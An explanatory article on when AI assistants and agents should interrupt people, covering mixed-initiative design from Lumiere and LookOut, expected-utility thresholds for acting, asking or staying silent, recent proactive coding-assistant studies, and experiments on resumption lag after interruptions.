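# When an AI system should interrupt a person: interruption costs and attention-sensitive questions

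## What a system decides when it interrupts someone

In research on human-computer interaction, an interruption is any message from a system that calls for a person's attention at a moment the person did not choose. Examples include a reminder that pops up over a document and a coding assistant's question about which of two files to change. Such messages can prevent mistakes, but they also take time, break concentration and use up some goodwill, so designers need a rule for when to send them. Researchers have worked on such rules since the 1990s, first for office software and now for language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to carry out whole tasks with tools such as a web browser or a payment service. An agent can do a lot between messages, so failing to interrupt when it should does more harm than it did in a spreadsheet.

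*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a traveller's request that an agent book a flight to London to show how much people leave out. The request gives no budget, preferred departure time or layover preference. A better model would not supply these details, because only the traveller knows them. Past bookings may offer hints, but the agent may still have to choose between a cheap flight that lands in the afternoon and a more expensive one that lands at nine in the morning, with no way to tell whether price or arrival time matters more to the traveller.

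The agent can interrupt the traveller in four ways during this trip. It might find an email about a meeting in London and propose to look for flights, which is an unrequested offer of help. If it can't choose between the two flights, it can send a clarifying question, which asks for missing information about what the person wants. Once a flight is picked, it can send an approval request, which asks the person to allow or refuse an action the system proposes. If the airline changes the gate, the agent can send an alert, which gives information and doesn't need an answer.

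The four interruptions differ most in what happens when the traveller does not reply. An ignored offer lapses, and an alert only needs to be read. If a question goes unanswered, the agent has to guess or wait. The agent should not make a purchase without an answer to its approval request.

Unlike the other three, approval requests also produce proof of who authorised what. In November 2026 Travelport, which connects airlines and hotels to booking platforms, and three other companies announced a live trial in which an agent found, paid for and ticketed a flight. According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), the traveller approved the exact booking and price beforehand, the payment would have stopped if the transaction didn't match the approval, and any further purchase would have needed a new approval. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes the record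 behind this as an audit trail for settling disputes. Because this proof is needed, an agent that is 99% sure what the traveller wants may skip the clarifying question but still has to send the approval request.

### Where mixed-initiative systems came from

A mixed-initiative system lets either the person or the machine take the next step, including starting an exchange, unlike a search box that waits for a query. The usual model is ordinary conversation, in which either speaker may raise a new point or ask the other to explain. Marti Hearst, introducing the essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (1999), defined the approach as a flexible strategy in which each party contributes what it does best at the most appropriate time. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) keeps this definition and stresses that the system has to keep deciding who should act, when,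 and how strongly to intervene.

Herbert Simon argued in 1971, before any of these systems existed, that an abundance of information produces "a poverty of attention" and a need to allocate attention efficiently among the sources competing for it (quoted in Jonaityte and Warglien, *Attention and Organizations*). Sending a message takes almost no effort, but it uses up the reader's attention.

By the 1990s many sources competed for computer users' attention, and designers disagreed about the remedy. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents two positions. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland favoured direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people act on visible objects and see the result at once. He showed a film browser that plotted some 1,500 films by year and popularity and let people filter them with sliders. He argued that people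 who can see and predict what the software does will feel in control and accept responsibility for their decisions. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory favoured interface agents, programs that learn a person's habits and act on that person's behalf. She replied that workloads grow until people have to delegate, however good the controls are, and said she would not repair her own car engine even if it had a perfect interface. When a person read an email, one of her laboratory's agents brought up earlier messages from the same sender without being asked.

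Shneiderman and Maes agreed more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called the two approaches complementary and said that users must never feel out of control, and Shneiderman said he might have written her last slide himself. Maes attributed much of their remaining disagreement to subject matter, because he studied trained professionals with well-organised data while she studied occasional users of a web that nobody had organised. The debate lacked a way to tell whether a particular intrusion was worth making.

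In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz thought agents were failing partly because of poor guesses about what people wanted, bad timing, and too little consideration of the benefits and drawbacks of acting. Several of his twelve design principles are about attention. A system should account for its uncertainty about the person's goals, consider delaying a service until it will be less distracting, ask when a doubt is important, and make its wrong guesses easy to dismiss. His email assistant, LookOut, applied these principles by calculating thresholds for asking and for acting, and comparing them with the probability that a person wanted help.

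### Lumiere and the Office Assistant

Horvitz had already worked on the problem for several years in the Lumiere project, which began at Microsoft Research in 1993 and tried to infer from people's actions what help they needed. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes experiments in which people of varying skill worked through tasks in Excel while experts in another room watched a copy of the screen and typed advice. The subjects thought the advice came from an experimental help system. The experts could often work out what a subject was trying to do, though seldom with much confidence. Their bad guesses did harm, because subjects took the wrong advice seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned. The expert, seeing this, concluded that the guess had been right and sent more of the same. With practice, the experts gave less advice and began to phrase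 it conditionally, as help for people trying to do a particular task.

The Excel prototype that followed could reason about roughly 40 problems a person might be having. It used a Bayesian network, a web of linked probabilities that a program updates as evidence comes in. Evidence included hunting through menus, undoing a command, and stopping suddenly after a burst of activity. The program also estimated the chance that the person would welcome help at that moment, and opened a small window only when this chance passed a threshold. The person set the threshold with a slider running from "bother me less" to "bother me more", which Horvitz calls a volume control in *Lumiere Project*. The window left the cursor where it was, and if the person ignored it, it disappeared with a short apology.

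Microsoft shipped the Office Assistant, remembered mostly for its animated paper clip, in January 1997. It became notorious for interrupting people, but it lacked the part of Lumiere that decided when to interrupt. It kept the Bayesian analysis for people who asked for help, but it had no lasting profile of a person's skill and considered only their most recent actions. The Office team wrote a fairly simple set of rules for unprompted tips. Horvitz recalls that when the researchers heard of this plan, they feared it would distract people. This is one side's recollection, and he reports no direct comparison of the two designs, so it is unclear whether Lumiere's own rule would have annoyed people less.

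Unrequested contact can be welcome. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) cites a study of ComPeer, a peer-support chatbot that starts conversations and regulates how often it does so. People who used it managed stress better and were more satisfied than people whose chatbot waited for them to begin.

### Expected utility and the value of an answer

Lumiere and LookOut are both based on expected utility, the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In the London booking, the agent might estimate a 70% chance that the traveller cares most about price and a 30% chance that arrival time matters most. Each result gets a score from 0 to 100 for how well it suits the traveller.

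| Flight | Price matters most (70%) | Arrival matters most (30%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, lands in the afternoon | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Dearer, lands at nine | 40 | 100 | 58 |

The cheap flight's expected utility is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. The more expensive flight's is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 100 = 58. An agent that has to choose now should book the cheap flight, but about three times in ten that flight will be useless to the traveller.

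If the agent asks and the traveller answers clearly, the agent books the right flight and scores 100. The value of information is the expected improvement in the system's result from having an answer, before subtracting the interruption cost. Here it is 100 minus 70, or 30 points. If a short message has an interruption cost of 5 points, the question is well worth sending. If the traveller is halfway through a presentation and the interruption cost is 40 points, the agent should book the cheap flight or, if the fare will hold, wait an hour.

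Whether the agent should ask also depends on the other figures. An agent that is 98% sure that price matters most expects 98 points without asking, so an answer is worth only 2 points and a 5-point question isn't worth asking. An agent that is still only 70% sure shouldn't ask either if it can exchange the ticket for a small fee. If a wrong booking then scores 90 instead of 0 or 40, the cheap flight has an expected utility of 97, and an answer is worth only 3. Dong and colleagues base their method on the same three considerations, which they call query ambiguity, task risk and cognitive load. A rule based only on the agent's confidence would treat exchangeable and non-refundable tickets alike.

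An answer therefore has value only if it could change what the agent does. If both flights serve the same meal, asking about food will not help the agent choose between them, however unsure it is of the traveller's tastes.

The calculation for an alert is slightly different, because the traveller is the one who learns something. In *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*, Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues take the value of telling the person now and subtract both the value the news would have when the person came across it anyway and the cost of the disruption. An alert about a gate change is worth little to a traveller who will pass a departures board in ten minutes. The benefit of an approval request is the harm that a refusal would prevent. If one booking in fifty is wrong and a wrong one wastes $400, asking for approval saves an average of $8 per booking if the traveller spots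 every error, or $4 if they spot half.

This arithmetic is easy, but the numbers are hard to get, because the agent isn't told the traveller's preferences or the value of a minute of the traveller's attention. Lumiere's slider avoided this problem by letting people set the threshold without assigning any numbers, and LookOut's users could either enter the utilities or set the thresholds directly.

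### What interrupting costs, and what silence costs

Interruption cost includes the time a person spends reading the message, thinking and replying, and then the time it takes to get back to work. Researchers call the gap between the end of an interruption and the first step back in the task the resumption lag. The person may also make mistakes in the interrupted work, or go in the wrong direction altogether, as Lumiere's subjects did. Interruptions also cause stress and annoyance. Over time, someone who has dealt with many messages gives the next one less attention. When the messages are approval requests, this decline is called approval fatigue, and it can lead people to click yes out of habit, so that the requests no longer work as a safeguard.

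*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that unrequested help is generally more disruptive the busier the person is. It adds that the disruption may be smaller than usual for someone who is already waiting for an agent to finish a step.

Staying silent can also cause harm. The agent can do the wrong work, such as planning three days of meetings around an arrival time the traveller never wanted. It can take a step that nobody can undo, such as buying a non-refundable ticket. It can also hold back news until it is useless. Vague instructions make the first two more likely, and they are common in business travel. *Seeking Value* (Mills, 2026), a *Newsweek* piece on a video series presented by the consultancy Cognizant, gives the example of a request to book within company policy, which doesn't specify whose policy applies or which of its restrictions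 govern the booking.

These harms can affect the person, their own work, or the agent's task. The person immediately has to deal with answering, resuming what they were doing, stress and annoyance, whether or not the message turns out to be useful. Errors and delays after an interruption affect the person's own work, which may have nothing to do with the trip. Wrong bookings and irreversible purchases are risks to the agent's task, and the traveller also pays for them if they happen. Late news can harm either the person's work or the agent's task. Asking can also slow the agent's task if the agent stops until the reply comes.

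A company can count cancelled bookings but not the fifteen minutes a traveller needed to get back into a report after an interruption, so a system tuned only on what the company can count will tend to interrupt too much. Some designers therefore also set limits that the system's calculation cannot override. In *Proactive AI* (2026), an agent that contacts people on its own initiative must stay within the user's authorisation, quiet hours and a maximum rate of messages. A policy outside the agent sets these limits, and the user can cancel any contact the agent has planned.

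## Choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing

In the flight example, the system could either book at once or ask first, because the traveller had already requested a flight. When nobody has requested anything, the system can also do nothing. Horvitz's 1999 model covers all three options. It applies when a system has some evidence that a person has a particular goal, such as putting a meeting in the calendar, and could help without being asked. Whether the system should act, ask or do nothing then depends on how probable the goal is.

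### The threshold for acting

Suppose at first that the system cannot ask. The person either has the goal (G) or does not (¬G), and the system either acts (A) or does nothing (¬A). Horvitz gives each combination a utility from 0 to 1:

- u(A,G): the system acts, and the person wanted it to.
- u(A,¬G): the system acts, and the person did not want it to.
- u(¬A,G): the system does nothing, and the person wanted help.
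- u(¬A,¬G): the system does nothing, and the person wanted nothing.

If p is the probability of the goal given the evidence, the two expected utilities are:

- Acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)
- Doing nothing: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

On a graph, each of these is a straight line as p runs from 0 to 1. Doing nothing starts higher, because an unwanted action is worse than none, and acting ends higher, because wanted help is better than none. The lines therefore cross once. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for p gives the crossing point, p*:

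p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] ÷ ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

The system should act when the probability that the person wants help is above a threshold. The threshold depends on what the person loses if the system acts when they don't want help, and what they lose if it does nothing when they do. It equals the first loss divided by the sum of the two. If the losses are equal, the threshold is 0.5.

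Suppose acting is worth 1 if the goal is present and 0 if it is absent, while doing nothing is worth 0.3 if the goal is present and 1 if it is absent. Acting when the goal is absent is then worth 1 less than doing nothing, and doing nothing when the goal is present is worth 0.7 less than acting. Acting is therefore better only when the probability of the goal is above p* = 1 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.59.

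Horvitz notes that these utilities depend on the situation. When a person is concentrating deeply on another task, an unwanted action is worse, so the threshold p* rises. A bigger screen lowers the threshold because an unneeded window covers less of the person's work. The threshold also falls when the person is in a hurry, because missing out on help is then worse. For example, if the value of inaction when the person has the goal drops from 0.3 to 0, p* falls to 0.5.

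### Adding a question

Asking, which Horvitz labels D for dialogue, has its own pair of utilities. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, and asking before a wanted action is usually worth a little less than just doing it. Suppose asking is worth 0.85 if the goal is present and 0.8 if it is not. These figures can be read as assuming that an honest answer leads to the right result, worth 1, and that asking the question reduces that value by 0.15 or 0.2.

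| Choice | Goal present | Goal absent | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1 | 1 − 0.7p |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.05p |

There are now two thresholds, and each has the same form as p*, with asking as one of the two options:

- Between doing nothing and asking: [u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] ÷ ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] + [u(D,G) − u(¬A,G)]) = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.55) ≈ 0.27
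- Between asking and acting: [u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] ÷ ([u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(D,G)]) = 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.15) ≈ 0.84

The system should stay quiet below 0.27, ask between 0.27 and 0.84, and act above 0.84. A question disrupts a busy person more, which lowers both values of asking.

| Person | Asking is worth | Do nothing below | Ask between | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.85 or 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.27 and 0.84 | 0.84 |
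| Busy | 0.70 or 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.47 and 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Very busy | 0.55 or 0.50 | 0.59 | never | 0.59 |

Asking has its largest advantage at p = 0.59, where acting and doing nothing are each worth 0.59 and asking a person who is free is worth 0.83. If interrupting a busy person lowers the value of asking by more than the difference, about 0.24, asking is not the best choice at any probability.

In the middle row, where p = 0.75, the system asks a free person but acts without asking when the person is busy, and one in four of those actions will be wrong. This happens because the example lowers only the value of asking. But an unwanted action is worse for someone who is concentrating. If its value also drops by 0.30, from 0 to −0.30, the upper threshold goes back up to 0.76 and the system asks again. A designer who lowers only the value of asking busy people will get a system that acts without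 asking more often when people are least likely to notice.

### LookOut

LookOut applied this model to Microsoft Outlook. When someone opened an email, it estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. The estimate came from a support vector machine, a program that learns from examples to separate two classes. It was first trained on about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that did not. Depending on the estimate, LookOut waited, asked, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment for the person to correct.

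The system filled in the draft by interpreting dates relative to the date of the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. If it could not work out a day and time, it showed the most likely week and let the person fill in the rest.

An offer can also come too early, while the person is still reading. The researchers measured how long several people stayed on a message before opening the calendar themselves. The time grew with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve, levelling off for long messages. LookOut delayed its offers to match this pattern. It could also learn one person's habits or use a fixed delay that the person chose.

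In its most sociable mode, LookOut spoke through an animated character and listened for a reply. If the person said "no" or "go away", the character nodded and disappeared. If the person ignored the question, the character waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when the estimated probability was higher or when the microphone picked up a "hmmm". Users could instead have LookOut put a red tick on its icon whenever it would have acted, and hover over the tick to see the intended action.

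Several of Horvitz's design principles can be read as ways to improve the utilities in the table. A question that times out politely is less disruptive when the person doesn't want it. The principle of "doing less" when uncertain, which produced the week view, limits the damage from a wrong guess. An always-available icon reduces the harm of doing nothing, because a person the system has overlooked can still ask for help. Continued learning improves p. When someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut saved that message as a new training example.

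The paper shows how to build a system like LookOut but reports no trial comparing it with a simpler rule, so it doesn't show how much the thresholds helped.

### How good are the inputs?

LookOut came with default utilities. A designer can check whether such numbers are reasonable by working backwards from the threshold for acting. Acting only when the probability that the person wants help is above 0.9 implies that an intrusion is nine times as bad as a missed chance to help. A designer who finds that ratio absurd has reason to move the threshold. Later researchers have tried to estimate part of the harm of an interruption from sensor data instead.

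The thresholds are correct only if the system's probability estimates are calibrated, meaning that the goal is present in about 70% of the cases where the system estimates 70%. In the worked example, a system that estimates 0.90 when the true probability is 0.60 acts, with an expected utility of 0.60, when asking would have given 0.83. Small errors near a threshold matter much less. A system that estimates 0.86 when the true probability is 0.82 also acts when it should ask, but it loses only 0.02 in expected utility.

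Goals are hard to infer from real work. In *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,246 professional developers for three days and tested whether language models could infer a developer's goal from the recordings. The best model named the goal correctly on its first attempt 13.6% of the time. The best agent, which could also search the project's files, reached 35.6%. These were models from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

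Earlier tests had mostly used activity generated by language models. The simulated developers in Li and colleagues' comparison rarely opened an irrelevant file or undid an edit, which real developers do constantly. Three small models trained only on simulated activity got worse at predicting real developers, so success on simulated tests may be a poor predictor of success at work.

An assistant that is right only one time in seven can still help if it can tell when it is right and stays quiet otherwise. Li and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, so their results don't show whether current models can do this.

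### PRISM

Even a correct guess about someone's goal may lead to an unwelcome offer. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) covers 25 months of comments by CodeRabbit, a tool that reviews proposed code changes. Developers accepted 36.4% of its reviews and rejected 56.3%, and the rest led to discussions. Of the rejected suggestions, 42% were valid but conflicted with the way the developers worked. Nearly a quarter of everything the tool sent was therefore valid advice that developers rejected.

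Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, deal with this by splitting Horvitz's single probability in two. Their system estimates the probability n that the person needs help and the probability a that the person would accept an offer. It learns both, while a designer sets the costs by hand. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, an offer the person declines, and M the cost of a miss, which is silence when the person needed help and would have accepted it. The expected costs are:

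- Offering help: (1 − a) × F
- Staying silent: a × n × M

Offering help has the lower expected loss when a is at least F ÷ (F + n × M). This is Horvitz's threshold with the loss from missed help scaled down when need is doubtful. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm and need is almost certain (n = 0.9), the system should offer help whenever the chance of acceptance is above 0.36. If need is unlikely (n = 0.1), the chance has to be above 0.83.

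The derivation multiplies a by n as though need and acceptance were independent, but people who need help are probably more willing to accept it. If so, the rule offers help too rarely. The derivation also counts no loss when a person accepts an offer, even if they didn't need it and spent five minutes reading it.

When the estimated chance of acceptance is within 0.1 of the threshold, PRISM reasons for longer, since more thought is most likely to change the decision there. This extra reasoning was used in about 11% of cases. It cut the share of unwanted offers from 28.9% to 21.2% and added about 20 milliseconds to the slowest responses. Reasoning at length about every case took much longer and left 24.8% of offers unwanted.

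Fu and colleagues used 233 sequences of events from coding, writing and daily life to test a small model trained this way. Of its offers to help, 22.9% were unwanted, compared with 27.6% for DeepSeek-R1, its larger teacher model, and 52% for GPT-4o, which had no special rule for when to speak. The small model still offered help in almost every case where help was welcome. Three language models, including DeepSeek-R1, judged which offers were welcome, but human volunteers found a similar gap between the small model and its teacher (25.9% against 29.7%).

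Calibration turned out to matter as much as the formula. Fu and colleagues also tried three rules on a model that had not had their training and whose probabilities were unreliable:

| Rule for offering help | Welcome chances caught | Offers unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 92% | 28% |
| Threshold from costs and estimated need | 72% | 32% |
| Threshold from costs alone | 39% | 40% |

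The crude rule did better on both measures. A team that can't check its probabilities against outcomes would do better to start with a plain cut-off. With the trained model, moderate distortions of the probabilities did limited damage, but severe ones made nearly half the offers unwanted or made the system miss more than 60% of the chances to help. Errors in the costs did little harm. Weighting false alarms almost five times as heavily relative to misses lowered the share of chances caught from 100% to 90% and the share of unwanted offers from 30% to 23%.

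The paper's appendix also prints the rule with its fraction upside down, which would make offers rarer as need increases. The appendix uses this version to calculate a summary score of benefit against burden, so that score is unreliable. The figures quoted here fit the correct version, with fewer offers as the penalty for false alarms rises.

The larger reservation is that the benchmark may overlook the concentration people lose when they are interrupted, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. According to Li and colleagues, language models simulated the activity in it, and a judge who only reads a log doesn't experience the interruption. Fu and colleagues add that fixed penalties for misses and false alarms are unrealistic, because misses get worse as a deadline approaches and false alarms matter less to someone who is visibly stuck. They also want firm rules to stop the calculation from suppressing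 a critical security warning.

### Trials with programmers

Most of the recent trials with people involve programmers, whose code editors record nearly everything they do. In *Need Help?*, a randomised experiment by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), 65 students worked for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one that also made unprompted suggestions. They completed 12 to 18% more tasks with the suggestions. Part of that gain may have come from the second assistant's access to the student's code, which the ordinary assistant could not see.

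*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) reports less benefit and a clearer drawback. Eighteen computer science students used three versions of a coding assistant, one that only answered requests and two that also stepped in unasked. The students took up 53% of the 398 unrequested interventions, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive. They needed about 19 seconds to make sense of each exchange with the assistants that stepped in, compared with 35 for the one that waited. They finished no sooner with the assistants that stepped in, though a trial this small could have missed a modest time saving. On a seven-point scale, they rated disruption at 4.6 and 3.8 for those two versions and 1.6 for the one that waited.

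The assistant made its worst guesses when it treated inactivity as a sign that a student was stuck. Students who had stopped typing were often thinking hard, and they preferred to ask for help themselves after failing to solve the problem.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of error in a field study of 15 professional developers, who used an assistant in their normal work for five days. The assistant offered a review when a developer committed code, which means saving a finished set of changes, and developers took up 52% of those offers. It also offered more help when a developer had just turned down one of its edits, on the assumption that the developer still needed something. Developers dismissed 62% of these follow-ups, and one compared them to advertising. A refusal is poor evidence that someone wants another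 suggestion from the same source, even though they may well still need help.

Even a very short delay before a suggestion can make people more likely to accept it. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) tested a code-completion tool for two months with nine regular users. Developers accepted 4.9% of suggestions when they appeared after every keystroke, 15.4% with a fixed pause of around a second, and 18.6% when the pause adjusted to each developer's recent acceptances. The first increase is convincing because instant rejections almost disappeared at the same time. The second is less certain, because the phases ran one after another without random assignment and the statistical test treated suggestions to the same nine people as independent.

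### Effects on later trust

Horvitz's equations evaluate one decision at a time, but a bad interruption can change how a person responds to later ones. Suppose an offer of help is worth 10 points if the person wants it and −4 if they don't, and there is a 40% chance that they want it. Its expected value is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6, so the system should make the offer. Now suppose each unwanted offer also has a 2% chance of making the person switch the assistant off for good, which would lose 300 points of future help. The added expected loss is 0.6 × 0.02 × 300 = 3.6, which lowers the offer's expected value to −2. A designer can include this loss in the utilities of unwanted actions and questions without changing the equations, but has to know how large it is.

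The trial by Chen and colleagues suggests that frequent interruptions can make people much less likely to prefer an assistant. One version of their assistant waited 5 seconds between rounds of suggestions instead of 20 and showed five at a time instead of three. Students still got more done with it than with ordinary chat, but the number who preferred it to ordinary chat was half the number who preferred the calmer version. A rule based only on finished tasks would not account for this drop. The busier version also lacked some of the instructions that guided the suggestions, so frequency may not explain the whole drop.

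Some assistants adjust to the person's reactions. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, the assistant initially offered help after 30 seconds of inactivity and added another 30 seconds each time the student ignored it. Al Awad and colleagues based the length of their assistant's pause on the developer's acceptances in the previous minute. Both methods adjust only after the assistant has annoyed the person. Acceptance is also an imperfect signal because, as Al Awad and colleagues note, developers may accept a routine snippet that they then rewrite, or reject a correct one over its style.

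Acceptance rates also leave out people who have stopped using the tool. In the study by Kuo and colleagues, the rates held steady over the five days, which the researchers took as a sign that repeated exposure did no harm, but the number of active users fell from 18 to 8. If the most irritated developers stopped first, the rates would have looked steady anyway. The same doubt applies to the CodeRabbit figures in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, where acceptance rose by about half a percentage point a month. The tool may have improved, or the teams that disliked it may have turned it off.

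## What interruptions cost people, measured in experiments

Horvitz's thresholds depend on how much an interruption costs, and people's acceptances and refusals show only part of that cost. Psychologists have measured more of it by interrupting people during a task and recording how they resume it. Their theories of why resuming is hard help designers guess the cost in situations that no experiment covers.

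### Why people lose their place

Someone who stops writing a report to answer a message has to remember afterwards what they were about to write. Psychologists once modelled this with a "goal stack", in which finishing the newest goal brings back the previous one intact. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argued that goals are ordinary memories, which fade and interfere with each other.

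In their theory, every goal has a level of activation, m, and a person acts on whichever goal is most active. Activation depends on how many times the person has called the goal to mind (n) and how long ago they formed it (T):

m = ln(n ÷ √T)

If the person stops thinking about the goal, its activation falls by ½ ln 2, or about 0.35, each time its age doubles. The goal therefore loses as much activation between 5 and 10 seconds as between 50 and 100 seconds.

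The interrupting task gives the person newer goals, which are more active than the old one. The old goal can become the most active again only with the help of a cue, such as a half-finished sentence on the screen. The person must have noticed the cue while thinking about the goal before leaving the task, and must see it again on returning. A cue works better if it brings few other goals to mind.

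According to the theory, the last few seconds before an interruption are important. Altmann and Trafton use the term "interruption lag" for the time between a signal, such as a ringing phone, and the interruption. A person can use this time to finish a step or to connect the unfinished goal to a cue, and Altmann and Trafton suggest people could learn to do this deliberately.

They tested the theory on existing data from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of disks from one peg to another and must remember several unfinished moves. New goals arose about every seven seconds. The theory implied that people should spend one to two seconds memorizing each goal, because with less time they would forget it and with more it would get in the way later. When planning, people took about 2.4 seconds per goal, including the time needed to work out the next one. This fits the theory,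 but it is only a rough test.

In the problem-state account, a problem state is an intermediate result that a person holds in mind during a task because the screen doesn't show it, such as the 1 they carry when adding 27 and 56. Borst argues in *The Problem State Bottleneck* (2012) that people can hold only one at a time. Borst, Taatgen and van Rijn apply this limit to interruptions in *What Makes Interruptions Disruptive?* (2015). If both the original task and the interrupting task need a problem state, the new one moves the old one into ordinary memory, and the person has to retrieve it when they return. This extra step isn't needed if either task has no problem state.

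Both accounts can be right, because a problem state that has moved into ordinary memory fades and needs cues, like any other memory. *Toward a Unified Theory of the Multitasking Continuum*, by Salvucci, Taatgen and Borst, combines such ideas in one theory that arranges multitasking by how long a person stays with one task before switching. The two accounts still lead to different predictions about what makes an interruption harmful.

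| Feature of the interruption | Memory for goals | Problem state |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | Slower return, with most of the added delay coming from the first seconds | Little effect by itself, because the old result is pushed out only once |
| More similar to the task | More harm if the same cues now bring other goals to mind | More harm only if both tasks need an intermediate result |
| More complex | More harm, because the person can't rehearse the old goal | More harm once the interruption needs an intermediate result of its own |
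| Announced in advance | Less harm if the person links the goal to a cue | Less harm if the person can finish the step first |

### Length and difficulty

In *What makes interruptions disruptive?*, Gillie and Broadbent (1989) ran four experiments with ten people each. Participants played a text adventure game in which they memorised a list of five or seven items, such as bread and stamps, and moved between places to collect them. Partway through some lists, the screen cleared and a different task appeared.

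| Interrupting task | Length | Seconds per item without interruption | Seconds per item with interruption | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sums | 30 seconds | 18.5 | 20.8 | No |
| Simple sums | 2 minutes 45 seconds | 19.3 | 21.8 | No |
| Memorising and recalling words | 2 minutes 45 seconds | 18.4 | 21.7 | Yes |
| Sums with letters in place of digits | About 51 seconds | 22.4 | 26.0 | Yes |

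The last row covers only the items people collected in the second part of each list, after any interruption. The other rows cover whole lists.

Gillie and Broadbent concluded that an interruption's length made no difference within this range, while its similarity to the game and its complexity did. The word task resembled the game because both involved remembering lists. The coded sums did not resemble it but took a lot of mental work. Having a chance to rehearse their shopping list before starting the coded sums didn't protect people from disruption.

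The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Simple sums slowed people by 2.3 and 2.6 seconds per item and the word task by 3.4 seconds, but experiments with ten people are too small to distinguish such differences reliably. In the word-task experiment, people may have been slower on the interrupted lists even before the interruption, which the interruption cannot have caused. The problem-state account also predicts some harm from simple sums, since adding two-digit numbers often means carrying a digit.

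The game displayed place names that strongly hinted at the items, such as a baker for bread, yet people still struggled to remember their items after a difficult interruption. Gillie and Broadbent point out that people saw these hints only after memorising the list, so they had not learned the hint and the item together. This detail fits memory for goals well.

In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) used a more sensitive measure to test whether the length of an interruption has an effect. Students programmed a simulated video recorder by clicking buttons in a regular order. Every 3 to 7 seconds the recorder disappeared and they had to follow a moving aeroplane with the mouse. The researchers measured the resumption lag, which is the time between the recorder's return and the student's first click.

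In the first experiment, with 12 students and interruptions of 3, 8 or 13 seconds, the lag averaged 1.55 seconds. Students who were working without interruptions took 0.95 seconds between clicks, so each interruption added about 0.6 seconds. Longer interruptions added more. A second experiment with interruptions of up to 58 seconds produced a curve that the researchers summarised as follows, with the lag in milliseconds and the length in seconds:

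Resumption lag = 1,032 + 189.4 × ln(length)

On this curve, the lag rises from 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption to 1.52 seconds after a 13-second one and 1.80 seconds after a 58-second one. The first 10 extra seconds of interruption add about as much lag as the next 45, as the memory-for-goals theory predicts.

The curve also explains why Gillie and Broadbent saw no effect of length when they compared interruptions of 30 and 165 seconds. Even if the curve kept rising at the same rate beyond the minute that Monk and colleagues tested, the difference would be about a third of a second, which is too small to detect in a game where each item took 20 seconds.

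The third experiment varied how demanding the interruption was, with 12 students in each group.

| During the interruption | Average resumption lag | Added lag per extra second of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.32 seconds | 11 milliseconds |
| Following the aeroplane | 1.61 seconds | 13 milliseconds |
| Comparing each spoken letter with the one before | 1.79 seconds | 39 milliseconds |

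The letter task left students little chance to rehearse their next click, and the length of the interruption mattered most in that group. This supports the memory-for-goals theory, but the problem-state account can also explain the higher average, since students had to keep the previous letter in mind. The aeroplane figure is less reliable, because the same task had added about 31 milliseconds per second in the earlier experiments.

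Hodgetts and Jones (2006), in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, found the same two effects in a different puzzle. People took longer to make their next move after longer interruptions and after more complex ones. In the version Monk and colleagues describe, the interruptions lasted 6 or 18 seconds, and telling people the length in advance made no difference.

These results mean that shortening a message saves reading time but hardly changes the resumption lag. On Monk and colleagues' curve, cutting the reading time from 50 seconds to 5 shortens the lag by less than half a second. Making the message easier to answer may help more, for instance by listing both flights with their prices so that the traveller doesn't have to remember or compare anything.

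The lag underestimates the cost of an interruption. Students in the recorder task only had to remember the next click, and the cursor and the selected button were still where they had left them. In *The Residual Disruption Effect in Interrupted Task Performance*, Monk found that interruptions kept slowing people down after their first action back in the task.

### Warnings and cues

Another set of experiments by Hodgetts and Jones (2006) tested the prediction about warning time. People returned to the puzzle faster if they had a brief chance to prepare before the interrupting task began, and more slowly if the visual cues had changed while they were away. Both results fit Altmann and Trafton's claim that a cue has to be present before and after the interruption.

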